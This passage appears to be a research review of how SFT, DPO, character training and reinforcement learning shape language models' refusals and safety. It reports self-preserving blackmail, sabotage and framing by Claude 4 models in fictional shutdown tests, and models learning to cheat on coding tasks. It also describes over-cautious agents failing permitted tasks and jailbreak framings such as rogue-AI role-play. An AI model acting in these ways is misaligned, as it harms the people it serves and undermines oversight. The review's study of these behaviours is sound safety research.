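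An agent that does nothing will pass most safety tests. An agent that avoids the tool can also do harm in its written answer, so Nawal and colleagues count both routes:

$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{call}) + P(\text{no call})\,P(\text{harm} \mid \text{no call})$$

Mistral-7B's total rate of harm was 67.2%, even though it fetched the page for only 7.8% of harmful requests, the lowest rate of the seven. It answered many of the other requests harmfully from memory.

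Usefulness has to be measured just as carefully, because an agent can fail a harmless task through caution or incompetence. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with four versions of each task, all using the same tools and a similar workflow. One version is ordinary and permitted, one looks risky but is permitted, one looks routine but is forbidden, and one is openly harmful. For example, deleting accounts might look alarming but have the owner's authorisation, while a routine tidy-up might delete another team's files. Judge models assess the whole trajectory and the final state of the simulated system, so an agent that makes a forbidden deletion and then refuses the task is still counted as unsafe.

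The table gives results for some of the 17 systems on 1,000 sets of tasks.

| System | Risky-looking permitted tasks completed | Safe on routine-looking forbidden tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 28.7% | 99.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 40.4% | 99.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 58.7% | 99.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.9% | 83.6% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.1% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B Uncensored | 90.2% | 66.4% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 4.6% | 78.7% |

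A safety score means little by itself. SmolLM3 was safe on more than three quarters of the forbidden tasks, but it could hardly complete any task. The uncensored version of Qwen3.8 completed 90% of the risky-looking permitted tasks, so the ordinary version must have been able to complete most of them but was too cautious to do so. That caution did prevent harm, since the uncensored version was much less safe on the forbidden tasks. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K3 were equally safe, yet Kimi K3 completed twice as many of the permitted tasks, so an agent can be less cautious than GPT-5.5 without doing more harm on this test.

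These systems were trained in different and mostly undisclosed ways, so the results don't isolate the effect of SFT or DPO. They do suggest a limit to what either method can teach in advance, because permission often depends on facts the agent discovers during the task. Yang and colleagues trained a separate module that revises the agent's reasoning just before each action, using what the agent has found so far, without changing the agent's weights. Across ten systems, the module raised completion of permitted tasks that looked risky by an average of 18.2 points and safety on forbidden tasks that looked routine by 5.4 points.

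## Does it survive later training?

Models usually get more training after safety training. Developers often train them further for general ability or style, and customers fine-tune released models on their own data. This later training changes the same parameters that produce refusals, usually with a loss that has no term to preserve those refusals. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues found that a small amount of later fine-tuning could undo a model's refusals, and that even harmless data weakened them somewhat. Newer results are mixed on how general this is. In one study, agents kept most of their safety training through a further round of DPO, while in another, training on a developer's own preference data made its models comply with more harmful requests.

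### Safety first, then helpfulness

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training Persists Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained agents for safety and then for helpfulness. The 144 tasks came from ToolEmu, a benchmark in which a second language model simulates the tools. Most of the requests are legitimate but become dangerous if the agent is careless. In one, the user asks for a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, for a named patient, without saying how much. Qwen 2.5 7B originally chose a dose itself and wrote it into the patient's record, but after safety training it asked the user to confirm the new dose.

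A judge model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. The guessed dose scored 1 for safety and 3 for helpfulness, while the question to the user scored 3 for safety and 2 for helpfulness. Plaut built preference pairs by running 27 models on every task and pairing attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points. Plaut then trained the agents with DPO and LoRA on half of the tasks and tested them on the other half. A different judge model scored the tests, so an agent could not do well just by learning the first judge's scoring patterns.

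To measure how much safety remained, Plaut compared three versions of each model:

$$\text{Persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{safety, then helpfulness}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}{S_{\text{safety only}} - S_{\text{helpfulness only}}}$$

$S$ is the average safety score. A persistence of 100% means that helpfulness training did not reduce safety, and 0% means that the model ended up no safer than one trained only for helpfulness.

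The first version of the paper, from March 2026, covered three models and reported 94% persistence with beta at 0.1 and 90% at 0.05. A revision in August added a fourth model, NeMo 12B, and lowered the average to 84%. Its title now says that safety training "may persist". Most of the drop comes from NeMo when beta is 0.1, where it kept only 64% of its safety gain, and from slightly lower figures for the original three models when beta is 0.05. Larger LoRA matrices gave 92% and 80% at the two settings.

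The table shows averages over the four models with beta at 0.1, calculated from the published scores.

| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness only | 1.46 | 2.21 |
| Safety only | 2.18 | 1.69 |
| Safety, then helpfulness | 2.05 | 1.83 |
| Helpfulness, then safety | 2.12 | 1.70 |
| Both at once | 1.97 | 1.71 |

These scores suggest that safety persisted because the helpfulness training did very little. On its own, it made the models neither more helpful nor less safe. After safety training, it recovered only 0.14 of the 0.53 points of helpfulness that the models had lost. So the experiment doesn't show that safety would survive stronger helpfulness training.

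Plaut suggests instead that safety training may have moved the models to a region of parameter space that is also nearly optimal for helpfulness, but says the real cause is unknown. Plaut also argues that the reference model can't be the explanation, because DPO constrained the models with a reference model in both stages, yet safety training moved them much further than helpfulness training did. This is a fair argument, but it doesn't rule out that the models had little to learn from the helpfulness pairs.

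### A preference dataset that weakened refusals

Olmo 3, an open family of models from the research institute Ai2, is the contrary case. Ai2 publishes the models' training data and intermediate versions, so outsiders can measure each stage's effect. The DPO stage uses Dolci, a dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs meant to improve the model in general.

Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, compared models before and after this stage. The researchers, mostly at the interpretability company Goodfire, used Dolci for two Olmo models and Llama-3.1-8B, and a similar dataset for Llama-3.1-70B. In all four models, DPO raised scores on general benchmarks but reduced refusals of both harmful and harmless requests.

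*Where Do LLM Values Come From* evaluated the 7B Olmo 3 model after each training stage and found that SFT made it safer and DPO then made it less safe. Goodfire's *Probe Based Data Attribution* reported a similar problem in the previous generation's 7B model, OLMo 2. After SFT, the model refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, but after DPO it complied with them.

In these models, DPO undid part of the safety gained from SFT. This happened even though DPO used the safer SFT model as its reference and penalized departures from it.

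### Tracing the change to individual pairs

Bhalla and colleagues wanted to predict such changes before training. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features. Ideally, each feature responds to one concept, such as refusing or citing scripture. They ran the SFT model on both answers in every Dolci pair and recorded which features became active.

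They then grouped features that tend to occur together, and sorted the pairs into 512 groups by the topics of their answers, ignoring which answer was preferred. For pair $i$ and feature group $R_m$, they calculated

$$u_{i,m} = \frac{1}{|R_m|} \sum_{g \in R_m} \big(\mathbf{1}[g \text{ active in } y_w] - \mathbf{1}[g \text{ active in } y_l]\big)$$

This is positive if the features appear more in the preferred answer $y_w$ than in the rejected answer $y_l$. A feature counts as active if it fires on more than a small share of the answer's tokens. The score for a group of pairs $B_k$ is its average minus the average for all other pairs:

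$$\Delta_{k,m} = \mathbb{E}_{i \in B_k}[u_{i,m}] - \mathbb{E}_{i \notin B_k}[u_{i,m}]$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a group of harmful requests disguised as fiction, refusal features are active in 10% of the preferred answers and 60% of the rejected ones. The average $u$ for this group is then −0.5. If the average for the other pairs is zero, $\Delta$ is also −0.5, and the method predicts that DPO will make the model refuse such requests less often. Subtracting the average for the other pairs removes effects common to the whole dataset, such as any tendency for preferred answers to be longer and so activate more features of every kind.

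The predictions closely matched the changes in Llama-3.1-8B's answers after DPO ($R^2$ = 0.9). A version of the method that started from features of the prompts reached an $R^2$ of 0.58. Both figures cover all kinds of concepts and use prompts from Dolci itself, so they don't measure how accurately the method predicts refusal rates on unfamiliar requests.

The researchers also used the method to find individual pairs that rewarded compliance. Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes a prompt that asks the model to play a rogue AI in a fictional world without ethics and find someone who sells a certain substance. The preferred answer plays along, and the rejected one refuses. After DPO, the model likewise tried to help with a request about an illegally modified handgun, framed as research for a thriller, which it had refused before DPO.

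Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, earlier used a related method to trace OLMo 2's problem. They represented the test prompts and the preference pairs by differences in the model's internal activity, then ranked the pairs by how closely they matched the harmful behaviour. Retraining on modified data confirmed that the pairs they identified contributed to the behaviour. Aranguri also worked on the Olmo 3 study, so the two studies are not fully independent.

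Ai2 says that Goodfire traced "part of" the Olmo 3 regression to such pairs. In Zbib and colleagues' Arabic experiments, DPO lowered the refusal rates of three models even though every pair with a harmful prompt favoured refusing. Some of the fall in Olmo's refusals may therefore come from DPO itself or from pairs that look harmless.

### Repairing the data or the loss

Once developers know which pairs teach compliance, they can delete them. Bhalla and colleagues compared this filtering with two methods that keep the pairs but change what the model learns from them.

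The more successful one was reward shaping, which subtracts a score for the unwanted concept from the reward:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\, s(x,y)$$

Here $s$ measures how strongly an answer expresses the concept, for example through the activity of a feature, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. Putting the new reward through the derivation of DPO gives

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\, m_\theta + \lambda\,(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l))\big)\big]$$

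Suppose $s$ is 1 for an answer that complies with a harmful request and 0 for a refusal, and $\lambda$ is 2. At the start of training, a pair that prefers compliance has a weight of 0.12 instead of the usual 0.5, because the added term already accounts for the preference. A pair that prefers refusal has a weight of 0.88. Filtering would remove the pair that prefers compliance but leave the other at 0.5. Reward shaping can therefore make a model refuse more than the data alone would. The added term has the same form as SafeDPO's offset, but uses a score from inside the model instead of a human label.

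Across models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, only reward shaping fairly consistently increased refusals of harmful requests without also increasing refusals of harmless ones. It kept much of the improvement in general ability. In its summary, Goodfire is more optimistic than the paper, presenting debugging as a way to get a similar improvement in performance with no loss of safety.

The other method, activation steering, changes the model's internal activity during training. When the researchers steered the model towards refusal while it processed preferred answers, training seemed to compensate, and the internal direction for refusal became less effective. Steering towards refusal on rejected answers worked better. If steering already pushes the model towards the refusal in a bad pair, training puts less pressure on the model to avoid refusing in general.

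These repairs worked less well for narrower problems. DPO on Dolci also taught Llama-3.1-8B to praise users for nonsensical physics theories, invent links on sensitive subjects and write odd fan fiction about fish. The best repair reduced all three on average, but the reduction was statistically reliable only for the invented links. Filtering out the fan fiction did not fully work, and the researchers found many more examples of it in the SFT data, so a developer who checks only the preference pairs can miss an earlier source of a behaviour.

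### Fine-tuning by customers

Customers who adapt a released model usually have less computing power than its developer, so they train a small number of added parameters. Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025), in *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, tested whether the choice of fine-tuning method affects safety. They fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on popular, harmless conversation datasets and tested the resulting 235 versions on 11 categories of harm.

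LoRA and IA³, which learns vectors that scale the layers' internal signals, preserved safety best. Prompt-Tuning and P-Tuning, which both train artificial tokens, reduced safety more often. Arif and colleagues used a similar prefix to make models safer, so this kind of training can evidently either increase or reduce safety. Taraghi and colleagues found nearly 50,000 adapted models on the sharing site Hugging Face, and about 96% of them used LoRA, so most customers already use one of the safer methods.

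The starting model mattered too. Llama 3 stayed fairly stable, Qwen2.5 became slightly safer, Gemma lost the most safety, and Mistral varied the most. Meta had trained Llama 3 for safety with SFT and then DPO, while Mistral's developer reported no safety training. The models also differ in their pretraining, data and design, and four models are too few to tell whether the safety training or another difference explains Llama 3's stability.

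Fine-tuning on code changed safety about as much as fine-tuning on conversations, so a customer's purely technical dataset may also affect refusals. Average scores could also hide drops in safety in particular categories, such as child abuse and adult content.

### Protecting behaviour during later training

A customer could try to preserve a model's safety by adding some safety examples to the new training data. Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues found in *Selective Generalization* that this isn't always enough. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on harmful medical advice, which is known to make models behave badly on unrelated subjects too. They wanted the model to learn only the bad medical advice, to test whether training can keep a new behaviour within its intended area. To protect the rest of the model's behaviour, they had about 300 examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers.

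Simply mixing in these protective examples slightly worsened behaviour on other subjects. Giving them more weight helped, but the model then learned less of the medical task. The best balance came from either applying a KL penalty to the protective examples or running DPO on pairs of good and bad answers alongside the medical training.

The KL penalty may have worked better than mixing because it preserves the model's own predictions instead of making it imitate given answers. DPO may have also worked better than mixing because it trains on rejected answers as well.

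In another test, Azarbal and colleagues trained Gemma-2b-it on mathematics problems in which users who proposed an answer were always right. The model became better at mathematics but also started agreeing with wrong answers. The protective data contained examples of the model correcting people about capital cities. Removing the part of each training step that conflicted with this data gave the best result, and the KL penalty also looked promising. The results varied a lot between runs, and they did not single out DPO in this test.

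The subject of the protective data also mattered. The model still agreed with wrong answers to mathematics problems unless the data included corrections of the same kind of problem. Neither experiment measured refusals, but if they behave similarly, examples of refusing to plan a burglary might do little to protect refusals about malware.

### Why the findings differ

The largest difference between Plaut's agents and Olmo 3 is probably what the later data rewarded. In some Dolci pairs, the preferred response complied and the rejected one refused, which directly opposed the earlier training. Plaut's helpfulness pairs may rarely have opposed it. In the metformin example, guessing the dose scored 3 for helpfulness and asking about it scored 2. Plaut only paired attempts whose scores differed by at least 2 points, so these two could not form a helpfulness pair, although they could form a safety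 pair. If many tasks were similar, helpfulness training rarely penalised the caution that safety training had taught.

The amount of training differed as well. Plaut's helpfulness datasets had 10,000 to 13,000 pairs, while Dolci has about 20 times as many. Safety also meant different things in the two studies. Plaut's agents mostly had to check before acting on a legitimate request, whereas the Olmo models had to refuse a harmful one.

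Refusals may also depend unusually heavily on particular examples. *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect* tried to remove behaviours from a 7B Olmo 3 model by filtering its SFT data. Many behaviours came back even when the model trained only on narrow data such as code, but refusal, the main exception, was much easier to filter out. If this also holds for DPO, fairly few pairs could weaken refusals, and a developer could restore them by finding those pairs.

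None of these studies gave the same later training to one model made safe by SFT alone and another made safe by SFT and DPO, so there is no good evidence that adding DPO makes refusals last longer. Until someone runs that comparison, a developer can't rely on a model's earlier safety tests and has to repeat them, on both harmful and harmless requests, after every later round of training.

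## Does teaching reasons and character generalise better than teaching refusals?

Refusal training often fails on requests that look different from the training data. For example, a model that has learned to refuse requests for help with burglary may answer one phrased as a scene in a novel. One proposed remedy is to teach the model why an answer would be harmful, or to give it a stable set of values, instead of only showing it when to refuse. In theory, a model that has learned why burglary hurts people should recognise the problem in the novel too. The evidence is encouraging, but most of it comes from the developers of the methods, and one recent experiment found that adding reasons made little difference.

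### Reasoning before the answer

The simplest way to bring reasons into the two-stage pipeline is to have the model write out its reasoning $z$ before its answer $y$. The probability of an answer is then a sum over everything the model might reason first:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_z \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

If the reasoning restates a disguised request in plain words, the answer depends on both the restatement and the disguised wording. But if the reasoning reaches a wrong conclusion, a harmful answer becomes more likely.

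In *Don't Command, Cultivate*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found that o1-preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model, avoided harmful answers to 17 of 20 disguised harmful prompts, compared with 13 for GPT-4o. But it also refused two of 20 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, while GPT-4o refused none. When asked for a graphic torture scene, o1 wrongly concluded in its reasoning that OpenAI's policy allowed it, and wrote the scene. The researchers then tried prompting, SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning on open models, and report that encouraging a model to analyse requests carefully made it safer. These were small, exploratory tests on models that are now old.

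Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, first tested whether ordinary refusals depend on reasoning. They trained simple classifiers on the output of each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The classifiers could tell safe answers from unsafe ones almost perfectly, even in the earliest layers, but could barely tell true answers from false ones on reasoning tasks, with accuracy just over 60% in later layers. When the researchers switched off the early heads most useful for reasoning, accuracy on reasoning fell to chance, while accuracy on safety hardly changed.

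Hu and colleagues conclude that refusals don't rely on deep reasoning. But the classifiers only show what information is present in the network, and harmful text may be easy to recognise from its vocabulary. Hu and colleagues also report that benchmark tests of the altered models support this conclusion.

Their remedy starts with SFT on harmful and ordinary prompts, each with written reasoning and an answer. About 15% of the remaining failures had sound reasoning followed by an unsafe answer, or faulty reasoning followed by a safe one. Plain DPO treats the whole output as one text, so it can't correct the faulty part more than the rest.

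Alignment-Weighted DPO (AW-DPO) has the model write several outputs per prompt, and a judge scores the harmfulness of the reasoning and the answer separately. Write $d_r$ and $d_a$ for the differences between the preferred and rejected outputs on these two scores. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{AW-DPO}} = \frac{d_r}{d_r+d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{reasoning}} + \frac{d_a}{d_r+d_a}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}^{\text{answer}}$$

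If the two outputs differ by 1 point in the harmfulness of their reasoning and by 4 points in the harmfulness of their answers, the reasoning gets a weight of 0.2 and the answer 0.8. If the preferred output has the more harmful reasoning, the formula makes the reasoning's weight negative, which reverses the preference for the reasoning alone.

The tests covered 44 categories of harm and 20 ways of disguising a request. Each cell shows the average harmful response rate under these attacks, then the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test.

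| Model | Safety SFT | Safety SFT with reasoning | Safety SFT, then DPO | Safety SFT with reasoning, then AW-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 26.0 / 43.8% | 7.6 / 44.1% | 9.1 / 41.5% | 3.4 / 45.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 11.3 / 52.0% | 7.6 / 51.6% | 1.0 / 50.6% | 0.6 / 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.2 / 60.5% | 5.4 / 58.9% | 1.0 / 58.0% | 0.8 / 58.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 / 48.3% | 6.6 / 55.4% | 3.8 / 41.5% | 0.9 / 54.7% |

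Adding reasoning to the SFT data made every model safer. It helped most with Llama-2 and Mistral, where ordinary safety SFT had worked badly. On the two Llama 3 models, DPO without reasoning had already cut the rate of unsafe responses to about 1%, which left little room for improvement.

Translated requests provide the best support for the hypothesis. Llama-2 gave harmful answers to 50.3% of them after ordinary safety SFT, 26.4% after DPO and 7.8% after SFT with reasoning. The corresponding rates for Mistral were 52.9%, 13.4% and 8.2%.

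Hu and colleagues highlight Mistral's MMLU score, which fell from 48.3% to 41.5% after plain DPO. That figure may be a mistake, because the plain DPO rows for Mistral and Llama-2 have exactly the same average and standard deviation. Compared with safety SFT, plain DPO lowered the scores of the two Llama 3 models by only 1.4 and 2.5 points, and AW-DPO lowered Llama-3.2-3B's score by more, 3.5 points.

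The table also compares plain DPO without reasoning to AW-DPO with reasoning, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the new loss. In a separate test on Llama-3.1-8B with identical data, AW-DPO did better than plain DPO on safety and MMLU. MMLU doesn't measure over-refusal, so some of the safety gain could come from the model being more cautious in general.

The trained models also stayed safe when an attack prompted them to skip the reasoning and answer directly. Training with reasons had evidently changed the models' answers even when they did not write the reasons out. This makes the method more robust, but it also makes it harder to attribute the models' safety to reasoning.

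More reasoning does not always make a model safer. Hu and colleagues found that two of Microsoft's Phi-4 reasoning models did much worse on safety than their own models. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) found that SFT on long reasoning made models more likely to produce reasoning that justified complying with harmful requests, and that checkpoints which did this more often also gave more harmful answers. The reasoning in the training data therefore has to be about safety, and developers have to check it as well as the answer. *Beyond Safe Answers* (2026) describes SaLT-DPO, a newer variant of DPO that scores the reasoning and the answer separately and ranks several outputs at once. The paper reports fewer unsafe statements in both than with other methods, and the average score of one 7-billion-parameter model on reasoning tests rose from 52.2% to 57.2%.

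### Training a character with DPO

Character training aims to give a model lasting traits, such as honesty or concern for people, that shape its response to any request. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues published the first open version of the method in *Open Character Training* (2025). They started from three small instruction-tuned chat models and ran DPO before SFT, the reverse of the usual order.

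Each of 11 characters had a constitution of about ten first-person statements. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, received the constitution and answered in character. DPO used these answers as the preferred ones and the small model's ordinary replies as the rejected ones. After DPO, the small model wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was then trained on them with SFT. This second stage therefore used on-policy data and could teach details that were not in the constitution.

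The researchers tested robustness by telling the models, in eight different wordings, to drop any role-play and respond naturally. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 characters each answer came from. It was more accurate for the trained models than for models that had only a system prompt, which suggests that the character had become the trained models' default behaviour.

In another test, the original model gave the first reply in a conversation, and the trained model continued after the user wrote "Tell me more". For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.79 after DPO alone to 0.95 after further SFT on the self-written data. The other two models improved by 0.11 and 0.20. The extra training itself may account for some of these gains.

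Neither test used harmful requests to measure safety. One sample prompt is a request for places to buy steroids, and every version of Llama shown declines, including the original, with differences only in tone. One of the 11 characters was a saboteur that hides bad advice in helpful-sounding answers, and it was trained the same way as the caring ones. The study therefore shows that DPO followed by SFT can make a character persist, but it doesn't show that a good character makes refusals generalise.

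Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) later tested generalisation more directly in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, though on attitudes to risk instead of refusals. They wrote a constitution describing an agent that avoids gambling with its resources, then trained four models on it by on-policy distillation, in which the model learns from feedback on its own outputs. The training never included the format of the test decisions, but the models still did about as well as models trained directly on that format. On unfamiliar decisions, they did better in two of the four cases. Character training can thus generalise better than direct training, but it did not do so reliably.

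### Reasons in Anthropic's training data

The strongest evidence for teaching reasons comes from Anthropic, which uses reinforcement learning as its later training stage. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) investigates why Claude 4 models sometimes behaved badly in fictional tests. In one test, an agent learns that the engineer who plans to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him. In two others, the agent can sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

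Most of the safety data for Claude 4 was chat without tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in situations this data didn't cover, the models fell back on expectations from pretraining, including those from science fiction about how an AI behaves. Claude Sonnet 4 also behaved worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

SFT on about 10,000 transcripts of similar scenarios, in which the assistant declined to misbehave, reduced the rate of bad behaviour across the three tests only from 22% to 15%. The researchers then generated new answers under a system prompt that encouraged ethical reflection, and removed that prompt before training. In these answers the assistant still declined to misbehave, but it also discussed its values and obligations. Training on them reduced the rate to about 3%. Both runs used the same training method and kind of scenario, so the larger reduction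 must come from what the answers said.

A third dataset was much less like the tests. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives advice, so the assistant never faces the dilemma itself. Three million tokens of this "difficult advice" worked as well as 85 million tokens of scenarios resembling the tests, which had reduced the rate of bad behaviour in the tests to about 1%. The advice data also gave the best result on a broader automated assessment of the model's behaviour. Training on the similar scenarios had improved the test scores but had not reduced bad behaviour much elsewhere.

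In the last step of preparing this dataset, Claude rewrote each answer to fit the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out the values Claude should have. Without that step, the rate was 19%, barely below the original 22%, so the subject of the training data was not enough by itself. Rewriting may have improved more than the reasons, for example by removing bad advice, so this result supports careful answers in general as well as explanations.

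Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, both written to resemble pretraining text. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not about blackmail. In experiments on a smaller model, the improvement lasted through reinforcement learning, which also rewarded harmless behaviour.

Character training did little, however, to prevent one model from learning the opposite behaviour through reinforcement learning. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, character training based on a constitution. They then rewarded it for breaking the rules, either by answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems or by cheating on coding tasks. It learned both easily, and started answering the harmful requests only slightly later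 than the original model did. The character-trained models also rationalised their harmful answers more.

Khursheed and colleagues also compared constitutions that grounded their rules in a value with constitutions that stated the same rules without that grounding. They found little difference in misalignment, honesty or ability. This counts against the hypothesis, but it does not directly contradict the Anthropic result, because Kutasov and colleagues varied the reasoning in the assistant's answers rather than the justification in a constitution. Explaining a rule in a document may matter less than showing a model how to apply the explanation to a hard case.

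### Rewarding good traits at OpenAI

Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether values can generalise without any training on documents about them (*Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, 2026). They listed 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and caution about serious risks. A language model wrote realistic conversations that tested these traits in 12 fields, such as health, law and engineering. Each conversation had its own criteria for a good response.

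These conversations made up 5% of the reinforcement learning data for one model. A baseline model received the same amount of training on ordinary data only. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared the two on 53 other evaluations, covering subjects such as deception, cheating on tasks and health advice. The trait-trained model did better on 44, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points over all 53. Its gain was statistically significant on 30 evaluations, and it did significantly worse on three.

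A stricter test used only health conversations for the 5%, and the model still improved on 17 of 19 evaluations outside health. On a test with impossible coding tasks, where higher scores mean less cheating, its score rose from 0.14 to 0.40. Memorising what to say about particular subjects would not easily explain these gains.

To separate the effect of the conversations from that of the reward, the researchers also trained a model on the same 5% of conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and instruction following instead of the traits. This model did not improve significantly on any of ten representative evaluations, while the model rewarded for the traits improved significantly on seven. So the conversations alone did not produce the improvement.

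Part of the improvement came with more refusals. The refusal rate rose from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday conversations. When the researchers compared only cases where neither model refused, the trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations.

The trait-trained model was also harder to corrupt. A prompt that told it to give bad medical guidance lowered its average score by 0.12, compared with 0.25 for the baseline. It also resisted harmful fine-tuning better, but in that test the researchers compared it with a model that had not yet been through reinforcement learning, so ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection.

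These results support the idea that training on values can generalise widely. They provide less evidence about teaching reasons, because the criteria rewarded good behaviour without specifically requiring the model to explain it.

### DPO or reinforcement learning as the second stage

Neither company compared its method with DPO. The two algorithms learn from different answers. DPO normally uses a fixed set of pairs, while reinforcement learning repeatedly samples answers from the model in its current state. In a common version, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and each answer $i$ gets an advantage based on its reward $r_i$:

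$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose a model answers a burglary request eight times, with six refusals that earn a reward of 1 and two harmful answers that earn 0.2. Each refusal has an advantage of about 0.6, and each harmful answer about −1.7. If all eight answers are refusals with equal rewards, every advantage is zero and the prompt has no direct effect on training. DPO still trains on a pair of refusals if one is labelled as better than the other. Training on such pairs made Razin and colleagues' models refuse less often.

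Like DPO, reinforcement learning depends on an earlier SFT stage, because a model that almost never refuses gives it almost no refusals to reward.

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, compared the algorithms directly on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They first ran light SFT on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. They then continued with more SFT, DPO plus an SFT term, or GRPO, using the same prompts and similar amounts of computing power. They also trained a fourth version with SFT and then reinforcement learning, using answers without written reasoning in both stages. They repeated each run with five different proportions of harmful prompts.

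Reinforcement learning with reasoning gave the best balance between resisting four kinds of attack and answering harmless prompts. Results for SFT and DPO changed little when the share of harmful prompts increased. Reinforcement learning without reasoning also did better overall than SFT with reasoning, so the choice of algorithm seems to have mattered at least as much as the written reasons. SFT with reasoning was still safer against GCG, but reinforcement learning without reasoning was safer against PAIR, in which another model keeps rewording the request.

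In early reinforcement learning runs with only harmful prompts, the model learned a different shortcut, giving short refusals, and began refusing harmless requests too. The researchers had to add harmless prompts, much as developers do with SFT data, and use a separate reward for helpfulness on them.

Even this comparison doesn't fully separate the algorithm from the data. The SFT version was trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers, while the GRPO version was trained on its own, and training on another model's answers can itself cause damage. DPO can also use fresh answers if a developer generates new pairs after each round. Hu and colleagues report that after three rounds, one such method, STAIR, had a harmful response rate of 1.3% and a higher MMLU score than a single round of AW-DPO on a similar chat model, which had a harmful response rate of 2.9%.

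Other comparisons don't consistently favour either SFT or reinforcement learning. *Beyond SFT* (2025) found that the safety gains from SFT on reasoning models varied with the dataset and that SFT often reduced reasoning ability, while reinforcement learning balanced safety and reasoning better. But in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, SFT scored 66.0% on competition maths problems, compared with less than 20% for GRPO on the same training prompts. That paper cautions against drawing a general conclusion, because the rewards and total computing power were not fully matched. Kutasov and colleagues say that reinforcement learning on their prompts, with suitable rewards, had similar effects to SFT. For their problem, the content of the training seems to have mattered more than the algorithm.

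A next experiment would be to teach reasons with DPO by ranking a refusal that explains itself above one that does not. Both responses in such a pair are refusals, so training on these pairs could cause the same collapse that Razin and colleagues observed. A developer trying this should first teach the explanations with SFT, then include pairs that rank a reasoned refusal above a harmful answer, and count refusals on new prompts throughout the DPO run.
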